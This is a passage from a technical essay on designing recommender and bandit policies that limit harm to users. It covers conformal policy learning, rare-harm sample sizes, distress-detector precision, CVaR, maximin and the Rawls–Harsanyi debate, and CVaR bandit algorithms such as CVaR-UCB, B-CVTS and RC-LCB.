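The 27% figure counts any rise in distress as harm, however small, so it is not an estimate of severe harm. The calculation also assumes that nothing unmeasured affected both where families lived and how they felt. Randomising the vouchers doesn't guarantee that, because families still chose where to live. A platform would face the same problem if it randomised its ranking rule but let users choose how long to watch.

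### Conformal policy learning

Bounds help someone judge a policy that already exists. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, build a policy that keeps the harm rate below a limit chosen in advance. "Conformal" methods, some of which can also filter feeds, rank a new case among past cases, and their guarantees hold even if the prediction model behind the ranking is poor. For a harm limit ε, the guarantee is

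P(the user gets the new policy, and it harms them) ≤ ε

A user is harmed if they have a bad outcome under the new policy but would have had a good one under the default. The guarantee limits the expected share of users harmed to ε, so with a million users and ε = 0.025, the expected number harmed is at most 25,000. Giving the new policy to a random 2.5% of users would satisfy the guarantee, but at most 2.5% of users could benefit. The aim is to give the new policy to as many suitable users as possible while keeping expected harm within the limit.

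The simplest version uses a trial that assigns half its participants to each policy:

1. **Prediction.** One part of the data trains models that predict each user's chance of a good outcome under the new policy (μ₁) and under the default (μ₀). The rest is for calibration.
2. **Proxy labels.** Nobody can see which participants the new policy would harm, so the method flags everyone it might harm: those who got the new policy and did badly, and those who got the default and did well. Anyone whom the new policy would harm gets a flag in either half of the trial. Many other people get one too, which makes the method cautious.
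3. **Selective calibration.** To reduce unnecessary flags, the method keeps only the more informative half of the trial for each type of user. If 20% of a type do badly under the new policy and 75% do well under the default, it keeps those who got the new policy, because only 20% of them have flags. This is the same minimum as in Kallus's upper limit.
4. **Ranking.** The method ranks users by predicted benefit relative to possible harm, (μ₁ − μ₀) / min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁). A high value means that a user looks safe to include.
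5. **P-value.** For each new user, it calculates

p = (1 + flagged people who look at least as safe) / (1 + all people kept for calibration)

The user gets the new policy only if p is at most ε and the models predict a benefit.

Suppose calibration keeps 999 people and ε is 0.025. If 14 flagged people look at least as safe as a new user, her p-value is 15/1,000 = 0.015, and she gets the new policy. If 39 do, her p-value is 0.040, and she stays on the default.

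This works because the new user can be treated as one of 1,000 people, together with the 999. If the new policy would harm her, she would have had a flag in the trial. In that case, she gets the new policy only if she is among the 25 safest-looking people with flags. She is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people, so the chance that she gets the new policy and is harmed by it is at most 25 in 1,000. This limit holds even if the predictions are inaccurate, although fewer people then benefit.

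In simulations with a 10% limit, the method stayed within the limit when people's two outcomes were as negatively correlated as possible. An earlier method that assumes the correlation is never negative far exceeded it.

Jin and Egami then used data from an experiment in which people who believed a conspiracy theory talked to a GPT model. The model either tried to talk them out of the belief or held a neutral conversation. A good outcome was a belief score below 50 afterwards, so persuasion "harmed" someone if they scored 50 or higher after it but would have scored below 50 after the neutral conversation. The harm limit was 2.5%, and the test group had 667 people.

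| Policy | People who get the persuasive conversation | Estimated harm rate | Estimated share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Conformal policy | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The method left out 62 people, which cut estimated harm by over a third but lost about a ninth of the benefit. The harm estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they use the flags. They also have a standard error of about one percentage point, so the theorem is stronger evidence than this test that the policy keeps harm at or below 2.5%.

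The guarantee is useful, but it covers only binary outcomes. If the cutoff is 50, a score that rises from 49 to 51 counts as much as one that rises from 10 to 100. A designer can reduce this problem by reserving "bad" for severe outcomes. The guarantee also assumes that new users come from the same population as the trial. Jin and Egami's method can correct for a different mix of known user types, but not for users who start to react differently.

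A more serious problem is that the limit applies to an average over all users. In the earlier example, the sad videos harmed 5,000 viewers in a million, or 0.5% of users. A policy could harm all of them and stay well within a 2.5% limit. Calibrating separately on one group gives that group its own guarantee, but only if the platform can identify its members.

A very low limit also restricts how many people can get the new policy. With n people in calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so at ε = 1 in 10,000 nobody can get the new policy until n reaches 9,999. Even then, if the safest-looking users have a worst-case harm rate of 1%, the method can include only about 1% of users. For rare harms, it will keep most people on the default.

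### How many people it takes to rule out a rare harm

If a policy causes a severe outcome in a share p of people, the chance of seeing no case among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance has to be 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the test requires about 30,000 people without a single case. If one case appears, the requirement rises to about 47,000 people. A policy that is safe enough can still fail the test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no cases among 30,000 people is only 22%.

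This calculation assumes that investigators find every case and that the outcome almost never happens otherwise. Most outcomes of interest, such as a depressive episode, also happen to people who don't use the product. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people have the outcome under the default and 11 in 10,000 under the new policy. A trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trial would still measure only the net change, because cases the new policy prevents offset cases it causes.

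### Why most alarms about rare distress are false

Platforms can't interview millions of people, so they rely on software that flags signs of distress. Suppose 0.15% of users are in distress, and a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 are in distress, and it flags 1,350 of them. It also flags 9,985 of the other 998,500. The share of alarms that are right, its precision, is

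1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A stricter detector might wrongly flag 0.1% of users and catch only 60% of those in distress. Its precision would be about 47%, but it would miss 600 people in distress instead of 150.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common distress is. The first detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true rate. An analyst can correct for this with

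true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The correction gives 0.15% if the false-positive rate is 1%, but 0.26% if the analyst assumes it is 0.9%. Published rates this low therefore depend heavily on how well the company has measured its detector's error rate, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures substantially.

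How much precision a platform needs depends on what an alarm triggers. Showing a helpline number to seven people who don't need it for each one who does causes little harm. False alarms are far more serious when they lead the platform to contact parents, send the conversation to a human reviewer or shut it off. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Missed cases are also a problem. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report that the safeguards did not give parents the warning they were supposed to get.

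## Choosing an objective that counts the worst outcomes

To choose between policies, a learning system needs a measure of harm and an objective, which is a formula that combines everyone's outcomes into one score. Different objectives can rank the same policies differently.

The three policies from the first example show how much the choice of objective matters. Policy A gives 990,000 people +1 a week and 10,000 people −20, B gives everyone +0.70, and C gives 999,000 people +0.75 and 1,000 people −40. In the formulas below, X is the weekly benefit to a randomly chosen user, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, and severe harm means a loss of more than 10 units.

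### Eight objectives, three policies

| Objective (higher is better) | Formula | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.709 | A |
| Mean with a penalty on harm, λ = 20 | E[X] − λ·P(X < −10) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.689 | B |
| Mean-variance, r = 1 | r·μ − σ² | −3.58 | 0.70 | −0.95 | B |
| 5% quantile | lowest x with P(X ≤ x) ≥ 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | A |
| Cap on severe harm, ε = 0.2% | E[X], provided P(X < −10) ≤ ε | not allowed | 0.70 | 0.709 | C |
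| CVaR, τ = 5% | max over c of { c − E[(c − X)₊]/τ } | −3.2 | 0.70 | −0.065 | B |
| Maximin | lowest X | −20 | 0.70 | −40 | B |
| Extra weight on the worse off | E[g(X)], where g doubles losses | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.669 | B |

With λ = 20, each severely harmed person costs the policy 20 units on top of what that person loses.

*Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) applied mean-variance, an old formula from finance, to bandits. One motivating case was a clinical trial in which the treatment that works best on average has bad side effects for some patients. The designer sets a risk tolerance, r. At r = 0 only variance matters, and as r grows the ranking approaches a ranking by mean.

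But measuring risk by variance also penalizes unusually good outcomes. Suppose a policy D gives half of users +0.70 and the other half +10. Nobody is worse off than under B, but D scores −16.3, far below even A. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) gives an example of two uncertain costs with the same mean and standard deviation. A formula that uses only those two numbers gives both costs the same score, although one can reach 1 and the other never exceeds one third.

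The 5% quantile is a level that at least 95% of users reach. Only 1% of users do badly under A, so they don't affect its score, which would still be 1 if each of them lost 2,000 units instead of 20. C has the highest 0.5% quantile, and B has the highest 0.05% quantile.

A cap on the probability of severe harm has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many people cross the threshold but not on how far they cross it. Only the mean in this objective reflects the size of their losses, and C would still win if its 1,000 losers were at −49. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider such caps particularly useful when failure is clear-cut, as when a robot hits an obstacle. Harm to a person's mood or sleep is rarely that clear-cut.

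The last row uses a function g that rises more steeply at low levels of benefit, so an extra unit of benefit counts more when it goes to someone who has little. Doubling all losses is a crude version of this. A smooth curve such as g(x) = −exp(−x/10) puts much more weight on the very worst outcomes. It still ranks B first but puts A ahead of C.

### How CVaR works and why the tail level matters

CVaR averages the outcomes of the worst-off share τ of users. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* introduced a method that finds the cutoff for this group and optimises the average at the same time, so there is no need to identify those users first. In the formula, c is a trial cutoff and (c − X)₊ is the amount by which a user's outcome X falls below c, or zero if it doesn't.

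Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the score and subtracts P(X < c)/τ times as much. The score therefore rises until a share τ of users is below c, and then it falls. For policy A at τ = 5%:

- c = 0 gives 0 − (0.01 × 20)/0.05 = −4
- c = 1 gives 1 − (0.01 × 21)/0.05 = −3.2
- c = 2 gives 2 − (0.01 × 22 + 0.99 × 1)/0.05 = −22.2

The maximum is −3.2. Averaging directly over the worst-off 50,000 people gives the same value, since they are the 10,000 at −20 and any 40,000 of the 990,000 at +1. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to cases like this, where many outcomes are identical. Most of this literature measures losses instead of benefits, so its CVaR at the 95% level corresponds to τ = 5% here.

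The choice of τ can change the ranking:

| Tail level τ | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.709 | A, C, B |
| 75% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.696 | A, B, C |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.669 | B, C, A |
| 5% | −3.2 | 0.70 | −0.065 | B, C, A |
| 1% | −20 | 0.70 | −3.3 | B, C, A |
| 0.1% | −20 | 0.70 | −40 | B, A, C |

B is best at any τ below 70%, but the ranking of A and C reverses at about 0.2%. At τ = 5%, the tail holds 50,000 people, and A does worse because it harms ten times as many people as C. At τ = 0.1%, the tail holds only 1,000 people, all of them badly off under both policies, so only the depth of the harm counts and C does worse. Choosing the tail level is a value judgement, because no statistical argument can settle whether 10,000 people at −20 is worse than 1,000 at −40.

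One check, described by Royset, is whether one policy has a better CVaR than another at every tail level. If it does, a large class of reasonable risk measures will also rank it higher, and the exact choice of τ matters less. None of the three policies beats another in this way. A designer can also set limits at several tail levels, as *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) did for investments. Requiring a CVaR of at least −0.1 at 5% and at least −25 at 0.1% would exclude A for the number of people it harms and C for the severity of its harm.

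CVaR has a serious drawback as a sole objective because it ignores outcomes above the tail. At τ = 5%, even a large gain for the other 95% of users can't make up for a tiny loss to the tail. Adding the mean to the objective makes those users' gains count, though in this example B already beats A once CVaR makes up about 2.3% of the combined score.

CVaR also protects only what X measures. Chow and colleagues tested their methods on personalised advertising, where X was the company's revenue. The methods kept revenue in bad cases above a target but did not protect the people who saw the advertisements.

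### CVaR as a reweighted average

CVaR can also be written without any mention of a tail. Give each user a weight w, so that the average weight is 1 and no weight is above 1/τ. Then

CVaR_τ(X) = min over w of E[w·X], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/τ and E[w] = 1

This weighted average is lowest when the worst-off person gets the maximum weight, then the next worst-off, and so on until no weight is left. The weight runs out after exactly a share τ of users, all weighted equally, so the result is their ordinary average. For policy A at τ = 5%, the maximum weight is 20. The 10,000 harmed people then make up 20% of the reweighted population instead of 1%, so the weighted average is 0.20 × (−20) + 0.80 × 1 = −3.2.

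The reweighting result matters because platforms often don't know which users are vulnerable. Suppose a group makes up a share s of users, with s at least τ. Giving its members a weight of 1/s and everyone else zero is one of the permitted reweightings, so the group's average can't be lower than CVaR. If CVaR at 5% is 0.5, users under 18 average at least 0.5 as long as they make up at least 5% of users, and the same is true of users with depression. This holds even if the platform has no record of anyone's age or health.

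Royset points out that law or company policy sometimes forbids using sensitive data, which makes such a guarantee attractive. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) derives a CVaR-type objective from an earlier method that optimises for the worst-performing group of a fixed size.

Groups smaller than τ don't get this guarantee. Under policy A, the harmed 1% average −20, far below the CVaR of −3.2. The viewers harmed by sad videos in the earlier example made up 0.5% of users, so protecting them as a group would require a τ of 0.5% or less. The tail would then hold a tenth as many people as at 5%, so the system would have much less data about it. If the platform has group labels, it can apply CVaR or another risk measure to the groups' averages, as Royset describes.

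Optimising CVaR also protects against changes in the mix of users. Distributionally robust optimisation judges a policy by the least favourable population in a set. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) notes that this gives CVaR if the set contains every population in which each kind of case is at most a fixed number of times as common as in the data. CVaR at 5% is therefore also the lowest the average could fall if some kinds of user became up to 20 times as common. Optimising it doesn't protect against users starting to react differently to the same material.

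Changing the set of populations changes how much weight each person gets. CVaR gives the same weight to everyone well inside the tail, whether they are at −5 or −40. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) uses a different set, and the resulting objective ignores losses below a cutoff and squares the excess above it, so the largest losses count for more. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) proves more generally that every convex fairness measure equals a worst case over some set of weights that depend on people's rank.

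Giving extra weight to bad outcomes also magnifies errors. If B gives everyone exactly 0.70, but each measured score has normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the measured CVaR at 5% is about −1.36 rather than 0.70. Prediction models can also make the worst outcomes look better than they are. *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Margraf, Hanselle and colleagues, 2026) shows a model that smoothed over a narrow region of bad outcomes and so recommended one of the worst designs available.

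### The dispute over maximin

Maximin is the limit of CVaR, where the tail contains only the worst-off person. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists it, under the name of the statistician Abraham Wald, among four rules for decisions under ignorance, where nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. Without probabilities there is no expected value to maximise, so looking at the worst case makes some sense. But a platform that has run a trial can estimate how often things go wrong, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

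The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin a moral role. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing their society's institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold. He argued that they would judge each arrangement by how it treated the worst-off.

The economist John Harsanyi objected in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin lets a tiny risk outweigh any benefit. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules out the trip however safe the flight is. A recommender would raise the same problem if one policy gave 999,999 people +10 and one person +0.69, while policy B gave everyone +0.70. Under maximin, we would choose B, leaving nearly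 a million people 9.3 units worse off each to spare one person a loss of 0.01.

According to Harsanyi, following maximin amounts to acting as if the worst outcome were almost certain. In the reweighting formula, this means putting all the weight on the worst-off person. CVaR at 5% reduces the problem by giving nobody more than 20 times their weight in an ordinary average, but someone who shares Harsanyi's view could still ask what justifies that limit.

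Harsanyi proposed instead that we imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in the society and maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average. With the numbers above, that is A. But his utilities, unlike clicks or watch time, measure how much outcomes matter to people, as shown by the risks they would take. On this scale, a score of −20 implies that a user would give up a certain +0.70 for a chance of +1 as long as the risk of getting −20 instead was below about 1.43%. If the harm were worse than −29, B would have the higher average. Some disputes about objectives are therefore about whether the platform has measured the harm properly.

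Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first didn't depend on the second. This is a good answer to the flight example, which concerns one person's gamble, but Harsanyi also had examples about fairness. In one of them, two patients have pneumonia and their doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one. The first patient is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under maximin, the doctor gives the drug to the patient with cancer.

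Rawls defended maximin by saying that it doesn't apply to small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi answered that a country faces the same choice when it allocates medical care among hundreds of thousands of people, and he asked at what number the moral principle was supposed to change. Harsanyi's argument seems stronger to me. Even if Rawls is right, a company choosing a ranking rule looks more like the doctor than like the designer of a society, so Rawls's theory gives little direct support for using maximin in a feed.

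Harsanyi did accept maximin as a practical approximation, partly because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people's utilities. Maximin could be useful to a platform that can tell who is worst off but not by how much.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi defended different moral ideals, and that neither had simply made a mistake in decision theory. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds the argument for maximin unconvincing but adds that the plain sum of utilities is only one of many functions that morality might require us to maximise.

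One alternative is the priority view, which Derek Parfit defines in *Equality or Priority?* as the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike maximin, it lets large enough benefits to better-off people outweigh benefits to the worst-off. It doesn't say how much extra weight the worse off should get, which Parfit leaves to judgement. In the example, a little extra weight changes the result from A to B, which wins once losses count more than 1.45 times as much as gains.

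The priority view is closer to the last row of the first table than to CVaR. Parfit compares being badly off to being at high altitude, where breathing is hard whether or not anyone else is lower down. CVaR depends on how a user ranks against others. A user at −5 may be in the worst 5% today and outside it tomorrow because another 5% of users have fallen to −20. On the priority view, helping that user would matter just as much as before.

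Parfit also describes the objection that, if equality is valuable for its own sake, harming the better off is an improvement in one respect even if it helps nobody. Mean-variance has a stronger form of this flaw, because it can rate such harm as an improvement overall. Cutting the lucky half of policy D from +10 to +0.70 turns D into B and raises its score from −16.3 to 0.70, although nobody gains.

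### Equal risk beforehand, unequal outcomes afterwards

Suppose nobody can predict whom policy A will harm, and every user has the same 1% chance of −20. Each user's expected benefit is 0.79 under A and 0.70 under B, so A is better for everyone in expectation. But 10,000 people still end the week at −20.

Maximin picks A if it compares expected benefits and B if it compares outcomes. The priority view has the same ambiguity, and here the difference lies in the order of two operations. If Xᵢ is the benefit of user i, the designer can average either of these across users:

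- g(E[Xᵢ]), which weights each person's prospects
- E[g(Xᵢ)], which weights what actually happens to people

When losses count double, A scores higher than B if the weights apply to prospects (0.79 versus 0.70), but lower if they apply to outcomes (0.59 versus 0.70). *Another defence of the priority view* (Parfit, 2012) discusses how much actual benefits matter relative to expectable ones, and the moral difference between acts that affect one person and acts that affect several.

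The best argument for judging prospects is that every user could reasonably choose A for themselves. That argument requires users to face equal risk, and in a recommender they usually don't. A viewer with depression may face a much higher risk from a run of sad videos than other viewers do, even if the platform can't tell them apart and estimates the same risk for everyone. Judging outcomes is therefore the safer default.

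It also matters whether A harms the same people each week. If it does, each of the 10,000 finishes the year at −1,040. If it harms a new random 10,000 each week, about 41% of users have at least one bad week in a year, but only about 1.5% finish the year below zero. The weekly scores are the same in both cases, so the designer should calculate the objective over the period in which harm builds up.

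### When to use a hard limit and when to use a penalty

Limits and penalties are closely related. To maximise the mean while keeping severe harm within a limit ε, an algorithm can maximise

E[X] − λ·(P(X < −10) − ε)

An algorithm that enforces a limit adjusts λ itself, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is well within it. Chow and colleagues use this approach for caps on probability and for limits on CVaR. A designer using a penalty instead fixes λ in advance. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, interpret mean-variance as a limit on variance turned into a penalty.

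A fixed λ gives the designer poor control over how many people the policy harms. In the example, the penalty selects A if λ is below about 8.97 and B if it is above 9.25, so it selects C only in the narrow range between. If the penalty counts the units lost beyond 10 instead of the people harmed, no value of λ selects C. The designer can get C directly by setting a cap of 0.2%.

A fixed penalty can also lead to choosing a harmful policy when other users' benefits grow. At λ = 20, B scores higher than A. If an update raised the majority's benefit under A from 1 to 1.2, A's score would rise from 0.59 to about 0.79, and A would beat B. The same 10,000 people would still be at −20, so the cap would still exclude A.

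Hard limits give a policy no credit for reducing harm once it is within the limit, and a platform can deliberately cause as much harm as the limit allows. For example, giving A to a random 20% of users and B to the rest would severely harm exactly 0.2% of people and have a mean of 0.718, which is higher than C's.

Objectives with limits are also hard to learn when a policy is close to the limit. Zimin, Ibsen-Jensen and Chatterjee (2014), in *Generalized Risk-Aversion in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that a bandit can learn any objective that varies continuously with an arm's mean and variance. They also give an example where the objective jumps, and algorithms that favour uncertain arms, as UCB does, can keep choosing the wrong one. Learning is possible if no arm is exactly at the jump, but halving an arm's distance from it roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to tell which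 side the arm is on.

A hard limit is the better choice for severe harm that no gain to other users would justify. It requires a measure accurate enough to show whether a policy meets the limit, and a fallback policy that meets it. The working limit should be stricter than the real one, for example 0.15% instead of 0.2%, to allow for error.

A penalty is better for milder harms that come in degrees, if the designer is willing to state how much gain to others would outweigh them. At λ = 20, moving one person from +0.70 to −20 counts as a loss of 40.7 units, which is outweighed once 136 other people gain 0.30 each. A designer who would reject that trade no matter how many people gained needs a limit instead. Most platforms have to deal with both kinds of harm. They can first exclude every policy that breaks the limit on severe harm, then choose among the rest by the mean minus a penalty for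 milder harm.

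## Algorithms that learn under a worst-outcome objective

The last section ranked policies whose outcomes were already known, but a bandit algorithm has to learn the ranking from results that arrive one at a time. Each time it tries a bad arm, a user receives the result. In a CVaR bandit, the best arm is the one with the highest CVaR at the chosen tail level τ, and regret is the total CVaR lost by picking other arms.

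### A confidence-bound algorithm

Ordinary UCB adds an allowance for uncertainty to each arm's average. CVaR-UCB, which Tamkin and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead alters the arm's record of results. Liang and Luo (2023), in *A Distribution Optimization Framework for Confidence Bounds of Risk Measures*, describe the method for losses. For rewards, it works like this:

1. Try each arm once, and keep a list of the rewards from each arm.
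2. For an arm with n results, calculate a margin c = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of users below any given score is within c of the share in the data.
3. Assume the best case that this margin allows, by replacing the worst share c of the results with the highest possible reward.
4. Calculate the CVaR of the altered list. This is the arm's score.
5. Pick the arm with the highest score, record the new reward and repeat.

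Steps 3 and 4 usually amount to ignoring the worst share c of the results and averaging the next share τ. Here is one round with invented results on a scale from 0 to 10, with τ = 20% and δ = 5%:

| | Arm X | Arm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users so far | 1,000 | 100 |
| Results | 10% at 2, 90% at 6 | 20% at 1, 80% at 8 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| CVaR at 20% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin c | 0.043 | 0.136 |
| Score | 4.86 | 5.75 |

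The next user gets Y, even though its CVaR so far is much lower. If Y's results keep the same pattern, about 52 more users get it before its score drops below X's, and about ten of them have a result of 1. An ordinary bandit would keep using Y indefinitely, because Y has the higher mean. The working algorithm's margins have to hold in every round, so they are wider than these and its exploration lasts longer.

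The objective here is cautious but the learning is not. CVaR-UCB explores by treating the worst-off users of a little-tried arm as bad luck.

An older algorithm, U-UCB, leaves the list unchanged and adds c/τ times the full range of the scale to the CVaR. With the same margins, it would give Y to about 74 more users instead of 52. Tamkin and colleagues found CVaR-UCB better by an order of magnitude in experiments, but they could prove only the same regret bound for both. Liang and Luo proved a smaller bound, which replaces the full range with roughly the distance from the worst possible outcome to the edge of the tail.

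### A Thompson-sampling algorithm

Thompson sampling explores by chance instead of by adding an allowance. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, give a version called B-CVTS:

1. Start each arm's list with one made-up result, the highest possible reward.
2. In each round, draw random weights for the results on each list. The weights add up to 1, and every combination is equally likely.
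3. Calculate the CVaR of each weighted list.
4. Pick the arm with the highest value and add the real reward to its list.

Suppose Y's list is 1, 8, 8, 9 and a made-up 10, and X's is 5, 6, 6, 7 and a made-up 10, with τ = 20% again. If Y's draw puts 5% of the weight on the 1 and at least 15% on the 8s, Y scores (0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 8) / 0.20 = 6.25. If X's draw puts 10% on the 5 and at least 10% on the 6s, X scores 5.5, and the next user gets Y. But in about 41% of Y's draws, the 1 has a weight of 20% or more. It then makes up the whole tail, so Y scores 1 and the next user gets X. As the lists grow, the weights even out and each score settles near the arm's actual CVaR.

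Baudry and colleagues tested the algorithms on a crop simulator, where the arms were four planting dates for maize. One date had the highest mean yield, 3,629 kg per hectare. A later date had a slightly lower mean, 3,586 kg, but its worst 5% of seasons averaged 538 kg instead of 287. This was the total regret after 10,000 simulated seasons, in tonnes per hectare:

| Tail level τ | U-UCB | CVaR-UCB | B-CVTS |
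|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,128 | 760 | 192 |
| 20% | 4,867 | 1,024 | 202 |
| 80% | 1,411 | 888 | 287 |

B-CVTS needs to know the highest possible reward in advance. Setting it somewhat too high did little harm in these experiments.

### Why rarer harm takes longer to learn

At τ = 5%, only about one result in 20 falls in the tail, and the rest provide little information about the tail's average. Telling apart two arms whose CVaRs differ by Δ takes a number of tail results proportional to 1/Δ², and therefore a number of users proportional to 1/(τΔ²).

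A lower bound in Baudry and colleagues makes this precise. Any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem must, as the number of rounds T grows, try a worse arm at least about

ln T / K_inf

times. K_inf measures how much evidence one result carries, on average, that the worse arm isn't as good as the best one. Formally, it is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the arm's true distribution to any distribution whose CVaR is at least the best arm's.

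The formula is easy to apply when the reward is 0 for a severely harmed user and 1 for everyone else. An arm that harms a share p of users, with p below τ, then has a CVaR of 1 − p/τ. With a million rounds, two invented cases come out as follows:

| Tail level τ | Share harmed, worse and better arm | CVaR, worse and better arm | Users who get the worse arm | Of whom harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
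| 5% | 2.5% and 2% | 0.5 and 0.6 | about 23,400 | about 580 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% and 0.2% | 0.5 and 0.6 | about 238,000 | about 600 |

The bound is exact only as T goes to infinity, so these figures are approximate. The last column hardly changes because the algorithm learns from people who are harmed, and it needs about the same number of them however rare the harm is. In both cases, about 120 of them would have avoided harm on the better arm.

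Confidence-bound algorithms have weaker guarantees. Their regret bounds grow with ln T/(τ²Δ), so halving τ quadruples the bounds instead of doubling them. In the 5% case above, the bound on tries of the worse arm in a million rounds is more than two million, so it guarantees nothing.

The experiments suggest that this is a weakness of the algorithms as well as the proofs. With 30 arms and τ = 5%, Baudry and colleagues increased the number of rounds from 10,000 to 40,000. U-UCB's regret rose from 2,150 to 8,493 and CVaR-UCB's from 2,016 to 6,894, so both were still learning slowly if at all. B-CVTS's regret rose from 211 to 264. At τ = 1%, B-CVTS continued to perform well, while the regret of the other two was still growing linearly when the experiment ended.

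B-CVTS and M-CVTS, its counterpart for discrete rewards, were the first CVaR bandit algorithms proven to reach the lower bound. *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards* (Chang, 2026) extends the result to any risk measure that varies continuously with the reward distribution, including mean-variance. It also covers unbounded rewards, provided that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. Earlier proofs could not cover these cases because the algorithm draws one random weight per past result, and their error bounds grew too large as the number of weights increased. Chang limits this growth by grouping the results on a fixed grid.

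The theorem assumes a single best arm and a reward distribution in which no single value has positive probability. The second condition excludes yes-or-no records of harm, so a designer who uses them has to rely on the M-CVTS result. Both results also assume that each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which is doubtful for users whose interests change.

A larger τ speeds up learning but gives rare disasters less weight. To avoid underweighting them, Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Non-Parametric and Kernel Bandits*, replace CVaR with a formula that inflates small probabilities. The formula comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge gambles. With the parameter from one of their examples, a 1% chance of harm counts as about 8%, and a 0.1% chance as about 3%. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, regret grows at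 the same rate under this objective as under the mean.

The same formula gives extra weight to small chances of a large gain, so large gains for a few users could outweigh severe harm to a few others. It therefore seems better suited to modelling one person's choices than to protecting a population.

### Maximising the mean under a CVaR limit

The last section recommended a hard limit for severe harm, with the mean deciding among the policies that meet it. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, give a bandit algorithm for this, RC-LCB. Restated for rewards:

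1. Try each arm once.
2. In each round, list the arms that could plausibly meet the limit, meaning those whose estimated CVaR plus an allowance reaches it. The allowance is proportional to 1/τ and shrinks as the arm gets more tries.
3. If the list has any arms on it, pick the one with the highest average plus allowance.
4. If the list is empty, pick the arm with the highest CVaR plus allowance.
5. After the last round, report whether any arm is still on the list.

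If the three policies from the first section are the arms, requiring a CVaR of at least −0.1 at τ = 5% rules out A, even though it has the highest mean, and makes C the correct choice. Kagrecha and colleagues call an arm like A a "deceiver". They prove that the expected number of times RC-LCB picks a deceiver grows only with ln T / (τ²·g²), where g is the amount by which the arm misses the limit.

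This growth is slow, but the initial harm is large. RC-LCB's proof leaves constants in its allowance unspecified, so this example uses the CVaR-UCB margin at 95% confidence. While the margin, c, is above 1%, it covers everyone A harms, and A looks perfect. A drops off the list only when c falls below about 0.74%, which takes about 34,000 users, about 340 of whom are severely harmed.

The algorithm permits an arm until the data rule it out. Permitting an arm only once the data show that it meets the limit would prevent most of this harm, but the algorithm would need a known, tolerable policy to use in the meantime.

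If some arm meets the limit, the chance that RC-LCB wrongly concludes in its final report that none does is at most 1/T. Kagrecha and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with low regret can make such errors extremely rare, because low regret requires it to stop testing arms that look bad, and it would need those tests to determine whether the arms meet the limit.

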